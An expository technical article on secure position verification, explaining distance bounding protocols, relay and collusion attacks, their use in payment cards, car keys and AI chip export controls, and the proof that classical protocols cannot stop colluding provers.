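# Secure position verification against colluding provers

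## What a timed reply can show about location

Position verification checks, from a distance, whether a device is where its owner claims it is. A trusted station at a known position, called the verifier, sends a message to the device, called the prover, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply can only have come from nearby, and several verifiers in different places can combine their timings to narrow down where the prover is. Ordinary positioning finds out where something is, while verification tests a claimed location (Chung and Lee, 2018, *Impersonation with the Echo Protocol*).

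Several proposed uses of position verification rely on the same simple physics. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions checking that commands to a power grid come from the utility's own control centre and that payment requests come from a bank branch. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a proposal to locate exported AI chips by timing their replies to trusted servers.

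### From a time to a distance

Suppose a verifier sends a challenge and receives the reply after a round-trip time T. If the prover is at distance d, the signal has covered at least d on the way out and d on the way back, and the prover has spent some processing time p in between. With c for the speed of light, T cannot be less than 2d/c + p, which gives

d ≤ c(T − p)/2.

A verifier that does not know p sets it to zero and gets the looser limit d ≤ cT/2. Either way, the result is a distance bound, an upper limit on how far away the replying device can be. The bound holds only if the prover cannot predict the challenge, which is usually a fresh random string. A prover that guessed the string could send its answer early and seem closer than it is.

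When the verifier subtracts processing time, it may subtract only what the fastest conceivable prover would need. Suppose it allows 10 microseconds because the honest device needs that long. A cheat whose faster hardware needs only 1 microsecond can use the other 9 for signal travel, and so can be about 1.35 km farther away than the verifier calculates. Measurement error also limits precision. Čapkun and Hubaux (2006), in *Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks*, note that a radio wave covers 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of error in a round trip moves the bound by 15 cm, and that nanosecond precision requires dedicated hardware. No real protocol can distinguish the claimed point from its immediate surroundings. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, therefore assume that every cheat is at least a distance Δ from the claimed position,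 where Δ depends on the equipment.

A reply's timing can only set a maximum distance to the prover. A late reply is compatible with every location on Earth, including the claimed one, because the prover may be far away, may have waited before answering, or may have exchanged messages over a long route. Protocols therefore treat lateness as failure. In *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (2026), for example, a reply after the deadline receives the worst possible score for its round, whatever it contains.

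Which speed belongs in the formula? In vacuum light travels 299,792,458 metres per second, or about 300 km per millisecond, and a round-trip time of 1 ms puts the prover within 150 km. Glass slows light down. For a common long-distance fibre with a refractive index of 1.4675, *Optical Wireless Satellite Networks versus Optical Fiber Terrestrial Networks* (2021) gives 204,287,876 metres per second, roughly 200 km per millisecond, and the same 1 ms then corresponds to a bound of about 100 km. (Some authors write the formula with the one-way time, which doubles the number of kilometres per millisecond without changing the bound.)

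The speed in the formula has to be the fastest one available to a cheat, which may be much higher than the speed of the honest prover's signals. Most Internet traffic runs through fibre, and using the speed of light in fibre gives a smaller circle, but this assumes that the cheat has no faster link. *cISP* (2018) describes a network of microwave links between towers that carries data at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, and a cheat with access to such a link could be farther away than a fibre-based bound allows. Only the vacuum speed is physically impossible to beat, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Some short-range systems time ultrasound, which is far slower than radio, and Čapkun and Hubaux observe that two attackers with a radio link between them can make a distance measured this way look far shorter than it is.

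### From distances to a region

One distance bound confines the prover to a disc around one verifier (a ball, in three dimensions), and two or more bounds confine it to the overlap. For example, suppose two verifiers, A and B, are 200 km apart on flat ground and measure round-trip times of 0.8 ms and 0.9 ms. At the speed of light in a vacuum, these times place the prover within 120 km of A and within 135 km of B. The two discs overlap in a lens that is 55 km wide along the line from A to B and about 158 km long perpendicular to it. A third verifier, C, is 150 km north of the point on that line 90 km from A, and also measures a round-trip time of 0.8 ms. Its disc excludes the southern part of the lens, leaving a patch roughly 50 km across.

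At the speed of light in fibre, the same reply times would put the prover within 80 km of A and within 90 km of B. The verifiers are 200 km apart, so these two discs do not meet. Either the signals travelled faster than light does in glass or two different devices sent the two replies, but the timings alone cannot show which.

Extra delay enlarges the discs and their overlap, but the overlap still contains the prover as long as one prover sent all the replies and the speed in the formula is right. Čapkun and Hubaux use this to test a claimed position. A prover can delay its reply to seem farther from a verifier than it is, but it cannot seem nearer. If three verifiers form a triangle around the prover, any other point inside the triangle is closer to at least one of them than the prover is. To pretend to be at that point, the prover would have to answer that verifier sooner than physics permits.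 The argument fails outside the triangle, where some false positions are farther from all three verifiers than the prover is. In three dimensions, the test needs four verifiers, at the corners of a triangular pyramid.

### What it means to pass

A protocol can fail by rejecting an honest prover or by accepting cheats, and cryptographers measure these failures separately. Completeness is the probability that an honest prover at the claimed position passes. The soundness error is the highest probability that cheats of a stated kind pass when none of them is at that position. Neither number is very informative alone, since a protocol that accepts everybody has perfect completeness but is worthless.

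The usual way to reduce the soundness error is to repeat the test. If colluding provers can do no better in each round than guess one random bit, and the rounds are independent, they pass 64 rounds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion. Kavuri and colleagues chose that soundness error for their experiment. But an honest prover that answers correctly and on time in 99% of rounds passes 64 in a row only a little more than half the time. Real protocols therefore tolerate some failures, and need more rounds to reach the same soundness error.

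A soundness error applies only to the kind of cheat it was calculated for. A figure for one cheat acting alone does not apply to a group, nor does a figure for cheats without a secret key apply to cheats who have obtained it.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

If one device sent all the replies, timing by itself shows that some device replied from the claimed location, but not which device it was. Chung and Lee show how an attacker can exploit this in the Echo protocol, in which the verifier sends a random string by radio and the prover returns it by ultrasound, without cryptography. An eavesdropper waits until the verifier has confirmed an honest prover's location, copies the identity attached to the messages, and then requests access under that identity. The eavesdropper gets in even though the location check was correct.

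A timed reply can show that the device holding a secret key replied from a given place only if the protocol ties use of the key to the timed exchange. Akand and Safavi-Naini (2018), in *In-region Authentication*, require joint proof that the prover has the key and is inside the region. Checking the key first and the location afterwards would not be enough, because the prover could move between the two checks, or a second device could stand in for it during the timing.

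A key is a string of bits that can be copied, so a timed reply that relies on one can locate a particular chip only if no copy of the key exists outside that chip. Many modern chips can prove their identity by signing a message with a key that the manufacturer built in, a procedure called attestation. Attestation does not involve location, and *5G CATS* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation service confirms the state of a chip's firmware but not its location. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, and they propose recognising the chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of processors, though only in small-scale tests.

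Export control is mostly concerned with the claim that a chip is nowhere else that matters. This follows from the claim that the chip is here, since a chip cannot be in two places, but not from the claim that the key is here. If the owner has copied the key, a cheap device can answer in the permitted country while the chip computes in a forbidden one. A verifier who can trust the link between key and chip may need only a single distance bound, provided it keeps the chip out of the forbidden area. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km apart. A reply to a verifier in Gdansk after 1 ms puts the chip within 150 km, which does not rule out Kaliningrad. A reply in under about 0.67 ms would. Even then, the result holds only for the moment of the challenge, and the owner can move the chip the next day.

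### Why not simply ask for the satellite position?

IAPS estimates that GPS is accurate to about 3 metres in good conditions, compared with somewhere between 10 and 1,000 km for timing over the Internet. But a GPS receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and reports the result, so the verifier receives only that report. When the verifier times a reply, it makes the measurement itself, using its own clock.

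There are two ways to falsify the report. An attacker can feed the receiver counterfeit satellite signals so that it computes a wrong position; IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200. Or the owner can leave the receiver alone and alter what it sends. Čapkun and Hubaux regard the second as trivial, because whoever controls a device that computes its own position can lie about the result, and nobody else can check it unless the device contains a module that the owner cannot tamper with. Encrypting or otherwise protecting the satellite signals would help against counterfeits but not against a false report. Chips also present a practical obstacle, since satellite signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers notes in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

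So the timed reply is the coarser evidence but the harder to fake, at least for a single prover.

### When more than one device may be answering

The simplest way to cheat with two devices is to use one as a relay, which passes messages between a verifier and a prover elsewhere. If the distant prover has to compute the reply itself, a relay doesn't help against a bound that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because the path through the relay is at least as long as the straight one. It may help considerably against a bound that assumes fibre. Colluding provers, by contrast, are two or more cooperating devices, none at the claimed position, which can each compute replies and exchange whatever they know.

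Two colluders can produce the round-trip times in the example with verifiers A and B if each can work out the right answer for its own verifier in time. One is 20 km from A and delays its reply so that the round trip takes 0.8 ms. The other is 20 km from B and delays its reply so that the round trip takes 0.9 ms. Both distance bounds are true, because some device is within 120 km of A and some device is within 135 km of B, but there is no device in the lens where the discs overlap. Placing the prover in the lens requires assuming that the same device sent both replies, which the round-trip times don't establish.

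A classical protocol cannot enforce the assumption just by making each reply depend on challenges from both stations, timed to arrive together at the claimed position. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that no such protocol is secure without further restrictions on what the colluders can do. What, then, does the timing prove when several cooperating devices may be sending the replies?

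## Distance bounding for one device with a secret key

When only one device holds a secret key, a verifier can calculate the device's maximum distance, to within a few metres or less if the hardware is fast enough. Cryptographers call this distance bounding. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first protocol for it in 1993. According to *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols*, by Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, most later designs resemble either that protocol or the one in Hancke and Kuhn's *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005). Neither design protects the verifier against a key holder who has a helper closer to the verifier.

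### One bit at a time

The verifier wants to know that the reply came from nearby and that the key holder produced it. A digital signature would prove the second point, but it takes far too long to compute inside a timed exchange. If a signature takes 5 ms and the time varies by 1% from run to run, the variation alone is 50 microseconds, which corresponds to 7.5 km. Brands and Chaum therefore put the cryptography before and after the timed part.

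The prover first chooses n random bits, m₁ to mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them. The verifier cannot read the bits yet, but the prover can no longer change them. Hash functions are enough to build a commitment.

The verifier then chooses n random challenge bits and sends them one at a time. The prover immediately replies to each challenge αᵢ with βᵢ = αᵢ ⊕ mᵢ, where ⊕ (exclusive-or) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. For example, a prover that has committed to 1011 and receives the challenges 0110 replies 1101. The verifier times each round trip and uses the slowest to set the distance bound.

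Finally, the prover opens the commitment and signs the transcript (all the challenges and replies in order). The verifier checks the signature and checks that the replies fit the committed bits. The verifier doesn't time this last message, so the prover can take as long as it needs.

An exclusive-or of two bits needs a single logic gate, and dedicated hardware can answer within a few nanoseconds. Each nanosecond of round-trip time corresponds to 15 cm of distance, so an honest prover that needs 3 ns to respond seems 45 cm farther away than it is. The verifier can accept that error and subtract nothing for processing time, so that a dishonest prover can't use faster hardware to seem closer than it is.

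Longer messages bring a further risk. In the protocol that Čapkun and Hubaux use, the prover answers a string of challenge bits with a string of reply bits. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) showed that a dishonest prover can seem closer by guessing some of the reply bits and sending them early. The attack also works on two other published protocols.

### Cheating alone and cheating by relay

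Cremers and colleagues classify attacks by whether the key holder is honest, whether it acts alone, and whether anyone else involved is honest. This gives four types of fraud, all of which make a prover seem closer than it is. The first three have historical names that are not very descriptive.

| Fraud | The distant prover | Who is near the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | Dishonest, acting alone | Nobody who takes part |
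| Mafia fraud | Honest, and unaware of the attack | An outsider without the key |
| Terrorist fraud | Dishonest | An accomplice |
| Distance hijacking | Dishonest | An honest prover with its own key, unaware of the attack |

In distance fraud, the prover must send each reply before the challenge arrives. The commitment has already fixed mᵢ, so the correct reply depends on a bit the prover has not seen, and a guess is right half the time. (Without the commitment, the prover could send any bit early and choose mᵢ afterwards to fit.) The probability of guessing all n replies correctly is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in 4.3 billion for n = 32.

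Mafia fraud is the relay attack. Radu, Chothia and colleagues (2022), in *Practical EMV relay protection*, carried one out on a locked iPhone with a Visa card in Apple Pay. They relayed and altered messages between the phone and an ordinary shop reader to make payments of up to £1,000 without the owner's authorisation.

A relay cannot beat a bound based on the vacuum speed of light if the prover itself has to compute the reply. Here it has to, because the reply depends on the challenge and on mᵢ, which only the prover knows. If the prover is at distance d from the verifier, the outsider is at distance a from the verifier and b from the prover, and the relay's own electronics add a delay r, the round-trip time T satisfies

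T ≥ 2(a + b)/c + r ≥ 2d/c.

If the prover is 300 m away, T is at least 2 microseconds, however good the relay.

The outsider can try to avoid the journey by questioning the prover in advance with guessed challenges. It learns mᵢ from each answer and can then answer the verifier's real challenge correctly and on time. But the prover will sign a transcript containing the guessed challenges, which all match the real ones with probability only (1/2)ⁿ. The outsider cannot sign a corrected transcript because it does not have the key. The 1993 protocol's security against an outsider therefore depends as much on the slow signature at the end as on the fast exchange of bits.

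### Two rows of bits instead of a signature

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for contactless cards and similar tokens, which draw power from the reader and may need several milliseconds for one cryptographic computation. The verifier first sends a number that it will never use again. Both sides feed this number and a shared secret key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Both arrange the resulting 2n bits in two rows of n.

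The timed phase begins only after that. In round i the verifier sends a random challenge bit, and the prover answers with the i-th bit of the first row if the challenge is 0, or of the second row if it is 1. The prover then erases the unused bit. Looking up one of two stored bits takes only a few gate delays, and the protocol needs no commitment or final signature.

The drawback is a weaker guarantee per round. An outsider can again query the card in advance with a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right and the outsider gets the correct answer. Otherwise the card has erased the bit the outsider needs, and a random guess at that bit succeeds half the time. The outsider's chance per round is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. A dishonest prover acting alone has the same chance. It knows both rows, which agree in about half the positions, so it can safely answer early there and guess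 in the rest.

Over 32 rounds, an attacker's chance of success is (3/4)³², or about one in 10,000. To match Brands and Chaum's one in 4.3 billion, the card would need 78 rounds, somewhat more than the doubling Hancke and Kuhn mention.

If interference corrupts 1% of replies and the verifier requires 32 correct ones, it rejects an honest card 27% of the time. Allowing two wrong replies cuts this to 0.4% but raises an outsider's chance of being accepted to about one in 150, so Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs more rounds. In the 1993 protocol, one corrupted bit invalidates the signature unless the prover also sends the bits it received and transmitted, over a reliable and therefore slower channel. For this reason, Hancke and Kuhn expect their protocol to finish sooner on a noisy link, despite the extra rounds.

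The protocol must prevent an outsider from running the card twice on the same starting number with opposite challenges, which would reveal both rows and let the outsider answer every challenge. Hancke and Kuhn do this by limiting how fast a reader can drive the card's clock, or by having the card contribute a fresh number of its own.

### Where collusion enters

The relay argument holds only if the secret behind each reply is in one place, but in terrorist fraud the key holder sends that secret to an accomplice. Against the 1993 protocol, the distant prover only has to tell its accomplice the bits m₁ to mₙ beforehand. The accomplice answers every challenge correctly and on time, then forwards the transcript to the prover for signing. Against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover sends both rows. The verifier allows milliseconds for computing them, which is long enough to send them hundreds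 of kilometres. The fraud always succeeds, whatever n is, and the accomplice never learns the long-term key. Hancke and Kuhn state that they assume no such collusion.

Later designers tried to ensure that a prover could help an accomplice only by revealing its key. For instance, if the second row is the exclusive-or of the first row and the key, an accomplice who holds both rows can calculate the key. Cremers and colleagues point out that all such countermeasures assume the prover will not give its key away. The prover might keep the key secret because the accomplice could later impersonate it, or because the shared key could implicate it in the fraud.

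That assumption is reasonable for an employee with an access card, but not for an owner who controls both devices and has nothing to fear from either. If the hardware lets the owner extract the key, both devices can hold it. Cremers and colleagues count a distance bound as correct if the prover *or its identifying key* is within the distance. By that definition, the protocol has not failed when a nearby device answers with a copy of the key.

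Distance hijacking needs no accomplice. Cremers and colleagues imagine a thief with a stolen access card in a van outside a secure building. An employee inside starts the Brands and Chaum protocol and completes the timed exchange honestly. The thief jams the employee's final message and sends it on with the signature replaced by one from the stolen card. The verifier concludes that the stolen card is inside the building. The attack works because nothing before the last message shows whose key is involved. A defence against terrorist fraud does not help, since the thief does not mind revealing a stolen key.

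Cremers and colleagues found this weakness in every protocol they examined that followed Brands and Chaum's structure, and fixed it without adding messages or cryptographic operations. Protocols in the style of Hancke and Kuhn are more resistant, but may still be vulnerable when another distance-bounding protocol is running in the same place.

### Payment cards and car keys

Mafia fraud is the main concern for payment cards, since most cardholders don't want to help the thief. Specifications for Mastercard's contactless cards have included a relay resistance protocol since 2016. The terminal exchanges random numbers with the card, times the exchange, and compares the time with limits supplied by the card. After three failures, it rejects the payment. In 2022, Radu and colleagues knew of no commercial reader or customer's card that used the protocol. EMVCo, which manages the card standards,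 issued the current version (2.12) of the relevant specification, Book C-2, in July 2026. Its newer specification for contactless terminals also lists mitigation of relay attacks as a feature.

Such timing may not detect relays reliably. Radu and colleagues found that a test card's response time varied with its position at the reader, by enough for a relayed card in a good position to pass for a genuine card in a bad one. They propose moving the timed exchange down to ISO 14443, the radio standard that contactless payments use, where replies were faster and their timing more consistent. The card would then sign the exchanged numbers as part of the payment. *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments* describes the change as a new command in part 3 of that standard.

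The radio channel sets a coarser limit. Distance resolution is roughly the speed of light divided by the bandwidth, and Hancke and Kuhn calculate that an ISO 14443 card, with a bandwidth of roughly 300 kHz, gives a resolution of about a kilometre. A timing check on this channel can detect slow relays, such as two phones connected over an ordinary network, but it cannot show that the card is within arm's reach of the terminal.

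Ultra-wideband radio, which sends very short pulses over a large bandwidth, can resolve distances of centimetres. Poturalski, Flury and colleagues called it a primary candidate for distance bounding in *Distance Bounding with IEEE 802.15.4a*. Car makers have since turned to it because thieves relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside. In 2021, the Car Connectivity Consortium, an industry group, added ultra-wideband ranging in Release 3 of its Digital Key specification, using IEEE 802.15.4z, a later amendment of the same radio standard.

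A car key does not need full distance bounding, because its owner has little reason to pretend to be near the car. Čapkun and Hubaux describe a simpler method, authenticated ranging, in which the prover measures its own processing time and reports it to the verifier, so it does not need to reply within nanoseconds. This method protects against outsiders as well as distance bounding does, but a dishonest prover can appear closer by reporting a false time. It is therefore unsuitable for uses such as export control, where the device's owner may be dishonest.

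### Three verifiers around one prover

The triangle test of Čapkun and Hubaux, which they call verifiable multilateration, builds on distance bounding. Three verifiers each run the protocol with the prover, and a central authority computes the position that best fits the three distance bounds. The authority accepts the position if it lies inside the triangle formed by the verifiers and agrees with each bound to within a set tolerance.

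One prover cannot fake a position inside the triangle. Suppose the prover is at P and wants to appear at Q, inside the triangle. The perpendicular bisector of PQ separates points closer to P from points closer to Q. Added delay can fool a verifier on P's side of this line, but not one on Q's side. If all three verifiers were on P's side, the whole triangle would be too, and Q could not be inside it. At least one verifier therefore detects the false position, whether P is inside or outside the triangle.

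Measurement error leaves some room for cheating. Čapkun and Hubaux used published tests of ultra-wideband equipment over distances up to 50 m to calculate that the standard deviation of the computed position is below 0.5 m in the middle of the triangle and rises to 1 m near the verifiers. They set the tolerance at three standard deviations, or 3 m in the worst case.

All this applies to a single prover. Čapkun and Hubaux describe how an attacker with three copies of a device, all using the same identity, can place one beside each verifier and delay each copy's replies by the right amount. The copies then look to the verifiers like one device, which can seem to be anywhere in the triangle.

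Two copies are enough. Suppose the verifiers A, B and C form a triangle with sides of 100 m, and the claimed position is its centre, 57.7 m from each of them. One copy sits beside A and delays its replies by 385 ns. The other sits halfway between B and C, 50 m from both, and delays its replies by 52 ns. All three distance bounds are then 57.7 m, although the nearest device is 29 m from the centre. The same attack works for any claimed position inside the triangle, because the nearest point on the side BC is always closer to both B and C than the claimed position is. The copies do not need to communicate, since each can run the whole protocol with its own verifiers.

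Čapkun and Hubaux suggest using tamper-proof devices, whose keys an attacker cannot extract, or recognising each transmitter by small peculiarities of its radio signal. Both methods tie each identity to one device, which timing cannot do. The impossibility theorem of Chandran and colleagues shows that other earlier schemes for secure positioning also fail against colluders.

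## Why colluding provers defeat every classical protocol

Chandran and colleagues proved that no exchange of classical messages can keep out colluding provers. This holds even when every reply depends on challenges from all the verifiers, although no colluder has every challenge at the moment when the challenges meet at the claimed position. They presented the result at the CRYPTO conference in 2009 and published a journal version in 2014.

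### What the theorem states

"Position Based Cryptography" proves that "there does not exist a protocol to achieve secure positioning in the Vanilla model" (Theorem 1). The Vanilla model is the standard setting, which assumes no special limits on the colluding provers.

In this setting, the verifiers enclose the claimed position P in a segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. All messages travel at the speed of light, and computation takes no time. The verifiers can coordinate over a secret channel before, during and after the exchange. They can send anything to P at any time, and they record what comes back and when. The colluders also have a secret channel, and they know the protocol, every verifier's position and P. An honest prover's only credential is being at P, so it holds no key that the colluders lack.

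A protocol is secure if colluders, none of them at P, pass with only negligible probability. A negligible probability shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/κ as the designer increases a security parameter κ, such as the length of the challenges.

The proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem states, namely that against n verifiers, a group of at most n colluders can pass exactly as often as an honest prover at P. The soundness error is therefore at least as large as the completeness, so a protocol that accepts an honest prover 97% of the time also accepts these colluders 97% of the time. Repeating the test doesn't help, because 64 repetitions form one longer protocol, to which the theorem also applies.

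### The attack on a line

In a one-dimensional example, verifier A is at 0 km, verifier B is at 300 km, and the prover claims to be at 150 km. Light covers the 300 km in almost exactly 1 ms. At time 0, A sends a random string x and B sends a random string y. An honest prover receives both at 0.5 ms and immediately computes a public function f(x, y), such as a hash of the two strings. It sends the result to both verifiers, which receive it at 1.0 ms and reject any answer that arrives later.

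Suppose nobody is at 150 km, but colluder C is at 100 km and colluder D is at 200 km. C receives x at 0.333 ms, keeps it, and forwards a copy to D. D does the same with y. The colluders are 100 km apart, so both copies arrive at 0.667 ms. Each colluder then knows x and y, computes f(x, y), and answers the nearer verifier, which is 100 km away.

| Time in ms | Honest prover at 150 km | C at 100 km | D at 200 km |
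|---|---|---|---|
| Has x | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Has y | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Sends f(x, y) | 0.500, to A and B | 0.667, to A | 0.667, to B |
| Answer arrives | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both verifiers receive the right string at the right time, so more precise clocks would not expose the fraud. C could not do this alone, because its answer would reach A on time but take 0.667 ms to reach B, arriving at 1.333 ms. A single device can answer both verifiers by 1.0 ms only if it is at 150 km.

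C can be anywhere between A and the claimed position, even right beside A. If C is u km from A, it has y after (300 − u)/300 ms, and its answer takes another u/300 ms to reach A, so the total is 1 ms for any u. D has the same freedom on the other side.

### The general proof

For the general case, Chandran and colleagues draw a sphere centred on P, small enough that every verifier is outside it. A colluder stands wherever the straight line from a verifier to P crosses the sphere. The attack needs at most one colluder per verifier, and verifiers in the same direction from P share one. Let α be the time light takes to travel from the sphere to P.

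Each colluder listens only to the verifier behind it. It stands in the path of the signal, so it receives even a narrow beam aimed at P, α before the message would have reached P. It then sends the message to all the other colluders, delaying each transmission so that every colluder gets it exactly 2α after the interception. If light takes time t from one colluder to another, the delay is 2α − t, which is never negative because no two points on a sphere are farther apart than its diameter. The intercepting colluder also waits 2α before using the message.

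Each colluder therefore receives every message that an honest prover at P would receive, each delayed by α, and runs the honest prover's program on these messages. When the program would send a message towards a verifier, the colluder in that direction sends it α late but from a position α closer, so it arrives exactly on time. The colluder uses a directional antenna so that no other verifier receives the message.

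For example, suppose four verifiers are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the claimed position is at its centre, and the four colluders are each 15 km from the centre. Then α is 50 microseconds. Light takes 82 microseconds to travel the roughly 24.5 km between any two colluders, so each colluder holds a message for 18 microseconds before forwarding it.

More rounds of questions and answers make no difference. A verifier may choose its next challenge based on earlier replies, but the colluders' replies are identical to the honest prover's and arrive at the same times, so the verifier does the same thing in either case. Each colluder's lag also stays at α, however many rounds the protocol runs.

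If the protocol requires the prover to make random choices, the colluders need one more preparation. Suppose the prover must generate a random 64-bit number and send it to every verifier. Two colluders who choose independently will agree with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the verifiers will almost certainly notice a mismatch. To avoid this, the colluders can agree on a long list of random bits beforehand and have each copy of the prover's program read from it. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017) include this shared randomness in their model of the colluders in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*. They also consider assuming fewer colluders than verifiers, but reject this as unrealistic because wireless devices are cheap and small.

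Basing a protocol on a problem that nobody can solve in reasonable time, as cryptographers often do, does not protect it against colluding provers. The colluders do not have to solve the problem. They only run the honest prover's program, so any computation that is feasible for the honest prover is feasible for them. Chandran and colleagues show that the theorem therefore holds even if the verifiers have unlimited computing power and the colluders have only ordinary computers.

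Encryption does not prevent this attack. The prover could create a new key pair at the start, send the public key to the verifiers, and use the private key to decrypt their challenges. An eavesdropper would then learn nothing from the encrypted challenges. But colluders create the keys themselves, and if they use the same random bits, they all get the same private key and can each decrypt the challenges.

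### Six premises and how each can fail

If there are enough colluders, the attack depends on six assumptions about what they can do. In the one-dimensional example, each assumption has a specific effect on when the answers arrive.

1. **The colluders can copy every message.** Suppose C had to choose between keeping x and sending it on. If it keeps x, it can answer A on time, but D never learns x, and C's own answer reaches B only at 1.333 ms. If it sends x on, D can answer B on time, but D's answer reaches A only at 1.333 ms. Either way, one verifier hears a third of a millisecond too late. Buhrman and colleagues point out that the attack relies heavily on storing information in one place while sharing it with another. Anyone can do this with ordinary bits, but in general nobody can copy a qubit (a two-state quantum system, such as the polarisation of a photon), and quantum protocols start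 from that fact.

2. **The colluders know everything that the honest prover knows.** Suppose the answer also depends on a secret key inside a single device, whose hardware never releases it. That device has to produce both answers. If it is at 160 km, it receives x at 0.533 ms, and its answer reaches A at 1.067 ms, which is too late. Chandran and colleagues mention uncloneable, tamper-proof hardware as a way round the theorem, but they set it aside because they want position to be the prover's only credential. Keeping the function f secret would be no different from using a key, and the premise holds again as soon as the colluders obtain either one.

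3. **The colluders can stand between the verifiers and the claimed position.** Suppose guards keep every unauthorised device off the stretch between A and the 150 km mark. A colluder at 180 km cannot receive x before 0.6 ms, so its answer cannot reach A before 1.2 ms. In three dimensions the guards would have to search the whole ball around A that has P on its surface. This is feasible if A is in the same locked building as the prover, and hopeless if A is 150 km away. With the ball secured, A's distance bound is enough by itself and B adds nothing to the security.

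4. **The colluders know where the verifiers are.** Suppose a hidden station listens at 120 km, between C and the claimed position. It should hear the honest prover's answer at 0.6 ms, but it hears C's at 0.733 ms. A hidden station away from the line might hear nothing, because the colluders aim their answers at the verifiers they know about. This protection can wear off. Chandran and colleagues devised a search in which a device claims its true position but broadcasts its message into only half of the possible directions. If the verifiers accept, the hidden station is in that half, and if they reject, it is in the other. In a plane, nine such answers narrow a full circle to less than one degree. Several devices in different places can then locate the station, provided that they learn the verdicts and can try often enough.

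5. **The colluders' memory and speed match the honest prover's.** Suppose f takes 10 microseconds on the honest device and 30 microseconds on the colluders' hardware. The verifiers set the deadline at 1.010 ms, and the colluders' answers arrive at 1.030 ms. Moving along the line doesn't help, since every position on it gives the same arrival time. An owner who has two devices of the honest type, however, is as fast as the honest prover. Memory can matter too. If x is too long to store, C cannot keep it until y arrives, whereas at the claimed position x and y arrive together. The bounded-storage protocols of Chandran and colleagues exploit this difference.

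6. **The colluders' links run at the speed of light.** Suppose the verifiers send x and y as narrow beams that end at the claimed position, so that D can learn x only from C, and the colluders are connected by optical fibre. A message then takes about 0.490 ms to cover the 100 km between them instead of 0.333 ms, and both answers are 0.156 ms late. The colluders can reduce the delay by moving closer together, since each kilometre between them costs about 1.56 microseconds. If the verifiers tolerate 10 microseconds, colluders up to 6.4 km apart still pass. A slow link thus forces the colluders closer to the claimed position without stopping them.

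The last premise matters only for beams that the distant colluder cannot receive. If the verifiers broadcast their challenges, y reaches C directly at 0.667 ms, the same time the copy from D would have arrived. Similarly, in three dimensions, a broadcast that reaches P at some moment reaches every point on the sphere within α of that moment, which is soon enough for the colluder there. So if the challenges are broadcast, the colluders need no link during the protocol, only the random bits they agreed on beforehand.

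### What classical timing still achieves

The theorem applies only when the colluders are in certain positions. In the example, they can be anywhere between the verifiers. But if C moves 50 km beyond A, away from B, it doesn't receive y until 1.167 ms, and its answer reaches A too late, at 1.333 ms. Kavuri and colleagues derive the limits on the colluders' positions for two verifiers, including when the verifiers must allow some extra time.

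A correct answer to A depends on y, so a signal must travel from B to some device and then on to A. Let B send y at time s_B, and let A accept answers until time r_A. A device at distance l_A from A and l_B from B can contribute to this answer only if

l_A + l_B ≤ c(r_A − s_B).

The points that satisfy this inequality fill an ellipsoid shaped like a rugby ball, with the two verifiers at its foci and a long axis of length c(r_A − s_B). Relays don't get around this limit, because every device on a route from B to A must satisfy the inequality for the signal to arrive in time.

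The answer to A also depends on x, which A sends at time s_A, so the ordinary distance bound l_A ≤ c(r_A − s_A)/2 applies. Swapping A and B gives the two conditions for answering B. A single prover must meet all four conditions, but two colluders can divide them, with one device meeting the two for A and the other meeting the two for B.

In the example, the deadline of 1.0 ms leaves no spare time. The ellipsoid's long axis is therefore 300 km, equal to the distance between the verifiers, and the ellipsoid collapses to the straight line between them. A later deadline lets the colluders be off the line. The sizes below use a speed of 300 km per millisecond and give the ellipsoid's greatest extent along the line and across it.

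| Latest answer accepted | Region for one prover | Region for colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 ms | A single point | The 300 km line from A to B |
| 1.001 ms | 0.3 km along, 13 km across | 300.3 km along, 13 km across |
| 1.010 ms | 3 km along, 43 km across | 303 km along, 43 km across |
| 1.100 ms | 30 km along, 137 km across | 330 km along, 137 km across |

Collusion leaves the region's greatest width unchanged but stretches it along the line between the verifiers until it includes both of them. Verifiers can locate a single prover more precisely by reducing delay, but however small the delay, the region for colluding provers is at least as long as the distance between the verifiers. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that no classical protocol can verify a position remotely.

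The width grows roughly with the square root of the extra time, so even a small delay makes the region much wider. A delay of one microsecond, in which light travels 300 m, gives a region 13 km across. For two stations 195 m apart, the timings Kavuri and colleagues achieved in practice correspond to ellipsoids with long axes of about 273 m and 275 m.

Slow communication has the same effect as slow computation. If messages between the verifiers and the honest prover travel through fibre at 204 km per millisecond, the honest answer arrives only after about 1.47 ms, even if the cable is straight. The verifiers have to wait that long but must still calculate with the speed of light in vacuum, which gives an ellipsoid about 440 km long and 322 km across.

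If both verifiers receive correct answers in time, the devices that supplied them must have been inside the ellipsoid, which is informative even though the region is large. For example, a device 200 km from the midpoint, at right angles to the line, could not have supplied those answers because the ellipsoid extends only 161 km in that direction.

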